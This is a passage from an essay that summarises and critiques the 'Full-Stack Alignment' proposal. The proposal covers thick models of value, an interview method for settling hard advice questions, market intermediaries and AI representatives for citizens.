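*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing what institutions respond to. It traces how a person's wishes get lost as they pass up through a "stack" of institutions. For example, someone joins a social network because she wants closer friendships. The recommender system records how long she scrolls, the company counts her as a daily active user, and investors see revenue. Each part may work as intended without anyone trying to improve her friendships.

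Part of the problem, they argue, is that records of preferences don't distinguish what people value from what they choose out of habit, social pressure or addiction. Written principles such as "be helpful" are too vague to settle hard cases. They want AI and institutions to use "thick" models of value, which record what people care about, why, and how their values fit together.

One existing method is to interview people about a difficult choice, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some people begin with a position, for example that the Bible forbids abortion. When the interviewer asks what they would pay attention to when giving advice, they may mention whether the girl can talk to an older person she trusts. Participants then judge which of these considerations is wiser in that situation, and a program combines their judgments. In a representative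 sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and result were fair, even if the consideration they had raised didn't win. That is impressive for such a divisive subject, although nobody's income or power depended on the answer.

For markets, Edelman and colleagues suggest intermediaries that sign contracts on behalf of thousands of customers at once. An intermediary might pay a gym according to how healthy its members stay, so that the gym no longer profits from people who pay and never come. For governments, they suggest AI representatives that apply citizens' recorded values to new cases as fast as companies' AI creates them. If a company's AI tried to get permits for a project that would displace thousands of people, those people's AI representatives could negotiate before it was too late. The representatives would have to give reasons that people could check.

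This is the only one of the proposals that tries to make institutions serve people they don't need. Edelman and colleagues describe their approach as mostly theoretical, with few working examples. It also requires someone to make institutions adopt it. A social network that earns money from scrolling won't switch to earning it from supporting friendships unless customers, investors or the law force it to. An intermediary could press for the change on its customers' behalf, but only if those customers had money to spend, so people without wages would need capital or a public income before it could do much for them.
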